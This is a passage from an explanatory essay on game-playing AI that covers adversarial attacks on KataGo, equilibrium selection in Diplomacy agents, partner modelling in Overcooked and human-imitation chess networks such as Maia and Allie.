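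For the same study, Kramnik, one of the researchers, looked through 100 games from each of several matches between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero and described the versions' weaknesses. The version after 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions. The version after 32,000 steps underestimated long-term attacks on its king and overestimated its own attacks. An opponent who knew this could attack the later version in situations where a better defender would punish the attempt. Self-play also rewards attacks that recent copies defend against badly, but only for a while, because the same games train the defence and the program starts using a newer network every 1,000 steps.

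AlphaZero's games also contain features that are absent from human games, as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports. The paper describes how four leading grandmasters studied puzzles built around some of AlphaZero's concepts. The puzzles could teach them new chess, which again is knowledge about the board.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

If *v* is reliable only for games between players like the program, someone who plays very differently may be able to reach positions where *v* is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to find such a player for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an attacker against a fixed copy of it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The training method resembled AlphaZero's, with two important differences.

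1. The attacker learned only from its own moves in these games, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network instead of its own.

The attacker started from random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's results improved. Later they also increased how much KataGo searched.

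The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if the game were over. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and it won because the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory with enemy stones still in it. The threats in the LessWrong discussion are meant to do roughly the same thing, which is to make an opponent stop playing when it could have won by continuing. As one of the commenters predicted for a static simulated human, training against a fixed opponent found something that made the opponent give up. But KataGo's mistake had nothing to do with fear, and once the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

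Wang and colleagues repeated the training against this corrected version and obtained a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Yet amateurs easily beat this attacker, and KataGo is far stronger than any amateur. The three therefore beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which shows that the attacker wins by exploiting KataGo in particular.

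Unlike AlphaZero, the attacker has a model of another player, because its designers put KataGo's network into its search. The accuracy of such a model can matter a lot. When KataGo searched only eight positions per move, the first attacker won 15% of games if it treated KataGo as playing without search, and 88% if it simulated KataGo's search as well. The later attacker gained nothing from the more accurate simulation as long as KataGo searched no more than 128 positions per move. Against larger searches, Wang and colleagues found signs that it helps, even when the attacker simulates only a very limited part of KataGo's search.

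People could use the second attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. Without further training, the computer attacker did far worse against two of these programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This may be partly because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies.

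### What KataGo gets wrong

Assuming that the opponent plays like itself could hurt KataGo in two ways. Its search might fail to predict the attacker's strange moves, or its training games might contain too few of the positions that those moves lead to. The lost games point mainly to the second problem. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the ring is captured. Just before that, nearly all of the strange moves are already on the board, so KataGo is misjudging the current position rather than failing to predict those moves.

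Searching further ahead protects KataGo only partly. Against the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

This mistake can survive millions of games of self-play, because a copy of KataGo that hasn't learned to attack a ring won't punish another copy for building one. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to equilibrium play, which should in theory prevent such mistakes, and Wang and colleagues point out that real self-play tends to find and remove weaknesses that are easy to discover.

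The missing knowledge, though, is about Go, not people. A player with perfect knowledge of the game would beat the attacker without knowing anything about it. A perfect model of human opponents might not have helped KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. Ordinary human play evidently didn't lead to the critical positions often enough for anyone to notice, so a simulated human trained on ordinary games might not have reached them during KataGo's training.

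Removing the weakness wouldn't teach KataGo anything about people. A version that handled every ring correctly would still assign 0.50 to the frightening move in the earlier example, because fear would not affect how its copies play. The attacks show that self-play can leave large errors in *v* even for moves whose effects are entirely on the board, and effects on a person's nerves never enter the training games.

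### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. After this change, the existing attacker lost all 50 games against one of the later networks, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the defended program, the attacker won 47% of its games with a slightly different ring, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move.

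Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which had by then run for much longer. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

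| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
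| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, planning to recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so giving a program information directly doesn't guarantee that it will evaluate a position correctly.

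The nine rounds are the most informative about training opponents, because they partly replaced KataGo's copy of itself with a different opponent. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against and kept beating the earlier ones, but this didn't carry over reliably to new attackers that used the same basic idea. People find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The training did make KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows, but the ninth attacker still won often against KataGo with a much larger search. Training against a different opponent evidently improved KataGo's play mainly against that opponent and very similar ones.

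With its search switched off, the separately trained attacker no longer ran KataGo's network to predict replies, but it still won 13% of its games. Some of its skill must therefore be a learned response stored in its own network. The difference between 13% and the 81% it won with search doesn't measure the value of the opponent model, because switching off the search also removes the ability to look ahead.

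Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer to test whether the convolutional design causes the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The transformer trained on self-play games until it was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design isn't the cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently, and they name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and its own way of evaluating positions may have little reason to explore unusual positions.

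Proposed remedies include training against a varied population of opponents and updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. Such updates would let the program react to the particular opponent it faces, which a fixed network trained by self-play isn't built to do.

The KataGo project released its first official version with support for transformers on 29 July 2026. It describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and plans to use them for self-play too. These improvements are no reason to expect the networks to resist ring attacks. KataGo was already far stronger than any human player when it lost to the first of these attacks, and the transformer Tseng and colleagues trained lost to them too. The new networks will also still learn from games against themselves.

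## Games with partners: when other players' habits have to be learned

A human opponent's mistakes can't hurt a Go program that plays at equilibrium, but a human partner's mistakes can hurt a program that shares a reward with them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which a program moves and a person replies. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch that gives it 3 points if the person replies well and 7 if the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch that gives both players 8 points if the person replies well but only 1, the lowest score in the game, if the person replies badly.

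### Why the guarantee fails

Shared rewards also cause a problem even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose two players choose A or B at the same time, and each scores 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, because neither player gains by changing alone. Self-play will probably settle on one of the two by chance. If 80% of people choose B, a program that settled on A matches them only 20% of the time. It would do far better with B, but the rules treat A and B alike, so the program needs information about people to learn this, and more self-play won't help.

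Chess and Go may also have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable because each guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent. AlphaZero's training runs could therefore settle on different defences to the Ruy Lopez with almost no loss of playing strength.

A third player removes the guarantee even when the players compete for a fixed total. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they get half a point each and the other gets nothing. Otherwise everyone gets a third of a point. The total is always 1, but if Bob and Cat name each other, Ann gets nothing whatever she does, so no strategy guarantees her anything. Her best choice depends on the others' habits, so if Cat usually names her, she should name Cat.

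### DORA: superhuman with two players, average with seven

The board game Diplomacy combines both problems. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same moment. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit, including a rival's. Two players can therefore attack a third together, but only if their orders fit, because support for a move that the ally didn't make achieves nothing. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to guess one another's plans from earlier moves. (Cicero, a later system from Meta, plays the version with conversation.)

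*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Facebook AI Research agent that learned this game without any human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so a policy network proposes a shortlist for each player. The program uses a value network to estimate the outcome of the players' combined choices, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that one turn. Training then moves the policy network's probabilities towards those of the equilibrium, and the value network's estimate towards the equilibrium's value. The program also makes small changes to good candidates, and adds a changed version to the shortlist if it does better against the current equilibrium. This helps it find strong orders that the policy network would almost never propose.

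In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction that removes some of the luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable. An attacker trained against a fixed copy of DORA won 90.5% of games.

Diplomacy has seven players, so the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared totals, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. DipNet imitates human orders, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

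| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |

Among six SearchBots, DORA scored slightly less than an even share. It did better among the weaker DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA there. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs got almost nothing, so DORA isn't simply weak at Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the one people play. The last row of the table supports this conclusion. Two runs of the same method, with different random starting weights, did badly against each other, as players would in the matching game if one had settled on A and the other on B.

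Human data can determine which equilibrium training reaches. Another agent started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained policy network to propose orders. One copy of it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, which play like humans, but only 3.2% against six DORAs, which are also strong players.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that self-play alone can't guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computing power. For example, agents that learned from scratch to talk to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Self-play can also work in games with more than two players. It has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players gain little by cooperating, but this is an experimental result that no theorem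 guarantees.

### Anchoring the search to human habits

An agent for Diplomacy therefore needs to choose strong orders without straying too far from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, do this with a method called piKL. They first train a policy τ to imitate human players, and call it the anchor. The search then looks for the policy π that maximises

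Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the anchor. It is zero when the two are equal and grows when π often picks actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how heavily to penalize this distance.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must have the same value for every action, which gives

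π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Suppose people choose an ordinary action 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, so τ = (0.9, 0.1). The better action scores one point more, so *Q* = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × *e* ≈ 0.27. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 77% and 23%. With λ = 0.25, the better action's weight rises to 0.1 × *e*⁴ ≈ 5.46.

| λ | Ordinary action | Better action |
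|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.455 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The result also depends on how often people choose the action. If people chose the better action only once in a thousand times, λ = 0.25 would give it a probability of 5%. If τ gives an action zero probability, the formula does too, however high the action's score.

In Diplomacy, *Q* depends on what the other players do in the same turn, so the program applies the method to all seven players. It repeatedly draws an action for each player, calculates how each player's alternatives would have done against the actions drawn for the others, and updates the averages that serve as *Q*. DORA's search assumes that the other players also play its equilibrium, whereas piKL's assumes that they have human habits but depart from them when the gain is large enough. If the anchor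 gives every action the same probability, the method no longer accounts for human habits and approaches a standard model in which imperfect players make better choices more often than worse ones.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well the method predicts human orders in 226 games. With λ = 0.1, it was about as accurate as the imitation policy, but its average score against six copies of that policy was 1.4 times the policy's own. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. So staying near human habits slightly improved the agent's play with players that imitate humans. DORA's most probable order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time, which fits its poor results among agents trained on human games.

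### Diplodocus against people

A single λ implies that all players are equally attached to their habits. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values, so that the search includes some players who stay close to the anchor and others who mostly maximise their score. They used this search in place of DORA's equilibrium search during self-play and kept the same human anchor throughout. On most turns, the resulting Diplodocus agents search with values from 0.0001 to 0.1 for each player, but choose their own orders with the lowest. They therefore play close to their best while allowing for the possibility that others may be more conventional.

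They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The players were anonymous, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. They included High and Low, two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ, and BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy.

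| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 people and agents that played at least five games. Two people averaged higher than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one. The researchers caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High's lead of 4 points over BRBot is smaller than its own standard error, about 5.7 points. Its lead of 14 points over DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so the evidence that human data helps is much stronger than the evidence that the anchored search beats a best response. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too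 early by mistake.

Diplodocus's lead over BRBot was clearer in games among programs, where its two versions scored 28% and 29% against a varied population and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of about 1 point. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, explain why a best response to an imitation policy can perform poorly. The policy may play worse than the people it imitates, so an agent trained with it doesn't learn to respond to stronger players. The agent may also find odd actions that improve the simulated partner's play but confuse a real person.

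Hu and colleagues applied anchored search to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Their agent did better than human experts when each played with unfamiliar partners of varying skill. In a separate experiment, experts did better in repeated play with this agent than with a best response to an imitation policy.

Diplodocus has an opponent model in the broad sense that it predicts other players' orders from human habits. But on a given turn it uses the same equally weighted mixture of λ values for every player, so the mixture doesn't distinguish a reckless player from a careful one. Its success shows that knowing how people usually play helps, but doesn't show that the agent identifies how each opponent plays.

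### Overcooked: one human model as a training partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, some cramped and some with the cooks on separate sides of a counter.

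For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people and split them into two sets. They trained an imitation policy on one set to serve as a training partner, and a separate imitation policy on the other set to stand in for a person in the tests. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the imitation partner.

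In simulation, the agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person. They struggled to match even the imitation policy, which had learned teamwork only by copying people. The agent trained with the human model did much better, though not as well as one trained with the policy used in the test.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the others in three kitchens and about as much as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which the simulated person couldn't do. In the cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play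 agent always carried soup along the same route, even if someone was in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation policies also predicted the simulated person better than they predicted real people.

The habits look like the conventions in the matching game. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone went round the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the route the person chose.

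Carroll and colleagues doubt that the imitation partner helped only because its more random play exposed the agent to more situations. Training in a population should also have made an agent more robust, but it didn't solve the problem. Planning programs, which recalculate their plan from any situation they meet, also did badly when they assumed an ideal partner. But the researchers concede that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

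None of this requires the agent to infer anything about its particular partner. The self-play agents used a network without memory, and the agent trained with the human model presumably did too. Such a network can react to where the person is standing now, but it can't infer from earlier moves that this person is slow or always goes clockwise. Its adaptations are therefore learned responses to a typical person.

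### When it pays to infer who the partner is

An agent gains from identifying its partner only if the partner's characteristics change what the agent should do. Suppose half of all partners are quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the other half are the reverse. A team makes 10 soups if the partner gets the task that suits it and 4 if it doesn't. An agent that can't tell the partners apart averages 7, whichever task it assigns. One that can averages 10, so the information is worth 3 soups. For an action *a* and a kind of partner θ, with reward *R*, the general formula is

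value of the information = E[maxₐ *R*(*a*, θ)] − maxₐ E[*R*(*a*, θ)]

where E is the average over partners. The difference is zero if there is only one kind of partner, because the agent can simply learn which task to assign every time. It is also zero if the same action is best with every partner, for example because the agent is fast enough to do all the work itself.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this idea in Overcooked. Their agent had a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It was rewarded for the cooking, with no bonus for predicting or describing its partner. The partners were simulated and varied in how often they could act on each of two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The wait between actions ranged from one to nine steps in training,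 and the researchers tested the agent with partners of different speeds. Unusually, the agent could decide at each step which task its partner worked on.

The researchers compared it with three controls:

- an agent without memory
- a recurrent agent that trained with only one partner
- a recurrent agent that trained with varied partners but couldn't direct them

Across the five kitchens, the full agent made more soup than the memoryless agent and the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the task they were fastest at. To see what its memory contained, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each task from the recurrent network's internal state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the game went on, most of all for the full agent.

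Probe accuracy rose for the controls too, and the probes recovered more from the memory of the agent trained with one partner than from that of the agent that couldn't direct its partners. An agent that has met only one partner has had no reason to learn how partners differ, but a slow partner leaves traces in the kitchen, such as pots that take a long time to fill. A memory that tracks the kitchen will contain some of these traces, and a probe can detect them even if the agent doesn't use them. The full agent also assigned tasks better, which is stronger evidence for a useful partner model.

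The low result for the agent that couldn't direct its partners may have another cause besides a lack of incentive. In its test games, the partner switched tasks halfway through, so during the first half the agent had seen the partner do only one task. Any agent would have had trouble inferring the partner's speed at the other task from so little evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the swap, the agent mostly gave the new partner the task that partner did better, and the agent's internal state came to resemble its states in full games with such partners. A fixed response to an average partner wouldn't produce these changes. The agent revises its play as the evidence changes, like the program that counts throws in rock-paper-scissors.

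The agent's own speed also mattered. It struggled to learn to play effectively when the researchers made it slower. When they made it faster, it had less need to model its partner and settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on the partner. This resembles the game-theoretic answer to why AlphaGo doesn't frighten people.

### Blind agents

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were carrying, so they never saw their partner. The partner worked only on ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random. In testing, this ranged from almost never to nearly every step.

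| Blind agent | Soups per game |
|---|---|
| With memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| With memory, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

The agent could judge its partner's skill only from the partner's effects on its own work, such as whether a soup was ready when the agent reached the pot. AlphaZero's network also gets only indirect evidence about its opponent, and such evidence can apparently be enough when training rewards its use. Without probe results, though, the scores show only that memory and varied partners helped. They don't show how much the agent's memory represented the partner's skill and how much the agent simply learned to take over when soup was late.

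### Training an agent to predict its partner

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give their agent a direct incentive to learn about its partner. At each step, the agent must predict the next state of the kitchen from its memory and its own action. That state also depends on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires information about the partner. The researchers first trained partners by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, saving each one early, midway and late in training. They then froze these partners and trained the agent with them, again across many kitchens.

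The agent predicted simulated partners' movements well above chance, and people's movements above chance. A linear classifier could tell from the agent's memory whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it did so more accurately as the game went on. The same test failed on an agent trained only by self-play, even though that agent had also trained in many different kitchens. When 73 people played with the agents, those classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relation was loose.

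The researchers also compared what the agent did in the same situation with different partners. In one example, the agent held an onion and could use either of two pots. With a well-trained partner, it preferred the nearest pot, because that partner would probably add another onion there. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred to finish the soup already started in the upper pot. This comparison is similar to the earlier test for an opponent model, which holds the position fixed.

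The study doesn't show which part of the training produced the partner model. The self-play agent lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so either could explain why the classifier failed on it. Removing the prediction task from the full agent made it cooperate less well with unfamiliar partners, which suggests prediction helps. Only Mon-Williams and colleagues show a partner model forming without any reward for prediction, and they gave their agent unusually direct control over its partner.

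Training in varied kitchens can't replace training with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues used a simple game in which two agents score only if both go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions learned to handle new positions, but when it also had an unfamiliar partner, it scored only about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners.

### What a single unvarying opponent teaches

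If the other player is the same in every training game, an agent gains little from identifying that player. It can learn which actions succeed and repeat them, as the attacker trained against KataGo did in part. The Overcooked agent trained with one human model probably did this too. AlphaZero trained against changing copies of itself, but they added little variety because the best move is usually the same against each copy.

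The experiments with partners suggest that the static simulated human in the LessWrong commenter's proposal would make AlphaGo less likely to learn a representation of the person it intimidates. It might still learn one, since even the agent that trained with one partner contained some information about other partners' speeds.

An imitation network given only the current position draws each move from the habits of everyone in its data, so the human it simulates may play like a beginner on one turn and an expert on the next. An agent gains little from inferring such a player's skill, because the inference doesn't help predict the next move. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi model avoids this by taking a player's λ as an input, so one network can play consistently at different levels of skill. A Go program would have a similar reason to model a simulated human opponent if the opponent's strengths and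 weaknesses stayed the same throughout a game but varied between games, and if the best move depended on them.

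## What a network learns from records of human games

An imitation network may play like one consistent person or like a crowd, depending on whose games it learned from and what it receives as input. The training objective is the same in both cases. For each recorded position, training reduces

−log *p*(*a*)

where *a* is the move the person played and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it. This is the second term of AlphaZero's loss, with the person's move in place of the search's distribution **π**.

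As with that term, the average loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match the distribution it learns from. If 60% of people play move A in some position and 40% play move B, the best prediction is 60% for A and 40% for B. This holds even if A is a terrible move, because the loss doesn't measure how good a move is.

Many of these networks also have a value output trained on the results of the same games, so it estimates the result of a game between people rather than between copies of a program. If some players resigned as soon as they faced a frightening attack, their resignations would raise the network's estimate for the attacking side, an effect that self-play games could not have.

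### Experts only, or players of every rank

AlphaGo's first stage trained a single policy only on games between strong amateurs. Suppose 10% of strong players would capture a poisoned pawn in some chess position, and 70% of beginners would. A network trained only on the strong players predicts 10% and learns nothing about beginners. Adding an equal number of beginners' games without labeling which group played them raises the prediction to 40%, which is wrong for both groups. If each game comes with the players' ratings, the network can learn both figures, but it then has to learn which mistakes go with which rating.

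Blending can also make an imitator stronger than the people it imitates. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network that learns these frequencies and always plays its most probable move will always find the best one. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a network trained on human games played better than the people in those games once it favoured its most probable moves more strongly. Playing strength is therefore a poor measure of how closely a network resembles the players it learned from.

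### Maia against the engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, describe Maia, which adapts the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, to predict human moves. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500 and one player in ten is above 2000. The researchers trained nine separate networks on 12 million games each, one for every 100-point band from 1100 to 1900. (With 12 million games of self-play, Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength.)

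They tested the networks on 10,000 new games from each band, leaving out each side's first five moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. They compared the networks with versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training and with Stockfish limited to searching a fixed number of moves ahead.

| Program | Rating band it predicted best | Moves matched there |
|---|---|---|
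| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every engine in all nine rating bands. Each network was most accurate near the band it had trained on and less accurate above and below it. The engines showed no such pattern. For example, one middling version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. At nearly every level, stronger versions of Stockfish predicted people's moves better than weaker ones. Limiting Stockfish's depth is the usual way to give weaker players a fair game, but the mistakes this causes evidently differ from the ones people make.

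In Go, the human-trained network predicted professionals' moves about five percentage points more accurately than a self-taught one. In chess, *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger advantage when predicting weaker players. For players above 2000, Maia-2 matched 53.9% of moves and the best version of Leela, a self-taught engine, matched 48.7%. For players up to 1600, the figures were 51.7% and 40.5%, a gap of 11 points. The original Maia networks also did better than Leela on the harder test of predicting mistakes, matching human moves more often at almost every level of move quality, including serious blunders.

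Maia makes its predictions without tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a very small search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search shifts probability towards moves that lead to good outcomes, including moves the person would have overlooked. The anchored search used in Diplomacy limits this effect by penalising departures from human habits.

### Maia-2: one network that receives both ratings

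Because Maia's nine networks learned separately, they could predict that players rated 1400 find the right move, players rated 1500 miss it and players rated 1600 find it again. Tang and colleagues replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They trained it on 169 million games, increasing the share of games between players of very different strength. Its accuracy, averaged over three skill groups, was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Consistency improved more than accuracy, with the predicted probability of the correct move rising steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original networks.

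Supplying the ratings separately lets researchers hold a position fixed and change only the information about the opponent, which is the test for an opponent model described earlier. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's predicted move changed in up to 22% of positions when they changed the rating of the player to move, and in up to 6% when they changed only the opponent's rating. So Maia-2 does respond to the opponent's rating, but only slightly, and only because it is given that rating. Its response also copies how people adjust to stronger or weaker opponents, which may not be the best way to play against them.

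Tang and colleagues also used probes to compare the network's internal activity before and after the point where the ratings enter. The probes could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more accurately before that point than after it, where accuracy rose with the rating supplied. They could detect whether the player could capture the opponent's queen about equally well at every rating. The researchers suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. To predict a weak player's moves, it apparently computes a better assessment of the position than that player would make, then uses less of it than it would for a stronger player.

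### Allie: thinking time and resignation

A game record contains more than moves. Zhang and colleagues built Allie, a chess program with the architecture of a language model, which reads a game as a sequence of symbols. The sequence begins with the two ratings and the time limit, and continues with every move so far. Allie trained on 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022. Its loss for each move is

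−log *p*(*m*) + (*t̂* − *t*)² + (*v̂* − *v*)²

where *m* is the move played, *t* is how long the person thought about it and *v* is the result of the game. The hats mark the network's predictions of the last two. Resignation is one of the moves Allie can predict.

Allie uses the game records to learn when people resign, which is knowledge about the players as people. AlphaGo's networks had no data from which to learn this sort of thing, and AlphaGo resigned by a rule outside its networks. Allie's knowledge covers only resignations in ordinary online chess, though, and most of those probably come in positions that are already lost.

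One version of Allie searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer, with an average of 50 simulations per move. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. With this search, Allie's strength differed from the strength it was meant to match by an average of 49 rating points, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 57%. But the search barely improved Allie's predictions of human moves, raising the share it matched from 55.7% to 55.9%.

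### Maia-3

Maia-3 is the current member of the Maia series, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe its design. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how squares relate to one another in the current position. Its input is the position, the seven positions before it and both ratings. For a rating *k*, the network receives a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one:

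*e*ₖ = γ*e*_weak + (1 − γ)*e*_strong, with γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

A player rated 1500 is thus 70% weak and 30% strong. Monroe and colleagues tested the programs on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Network | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
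| Allie, with adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version, no earlier positions | 5 million | 54.0% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

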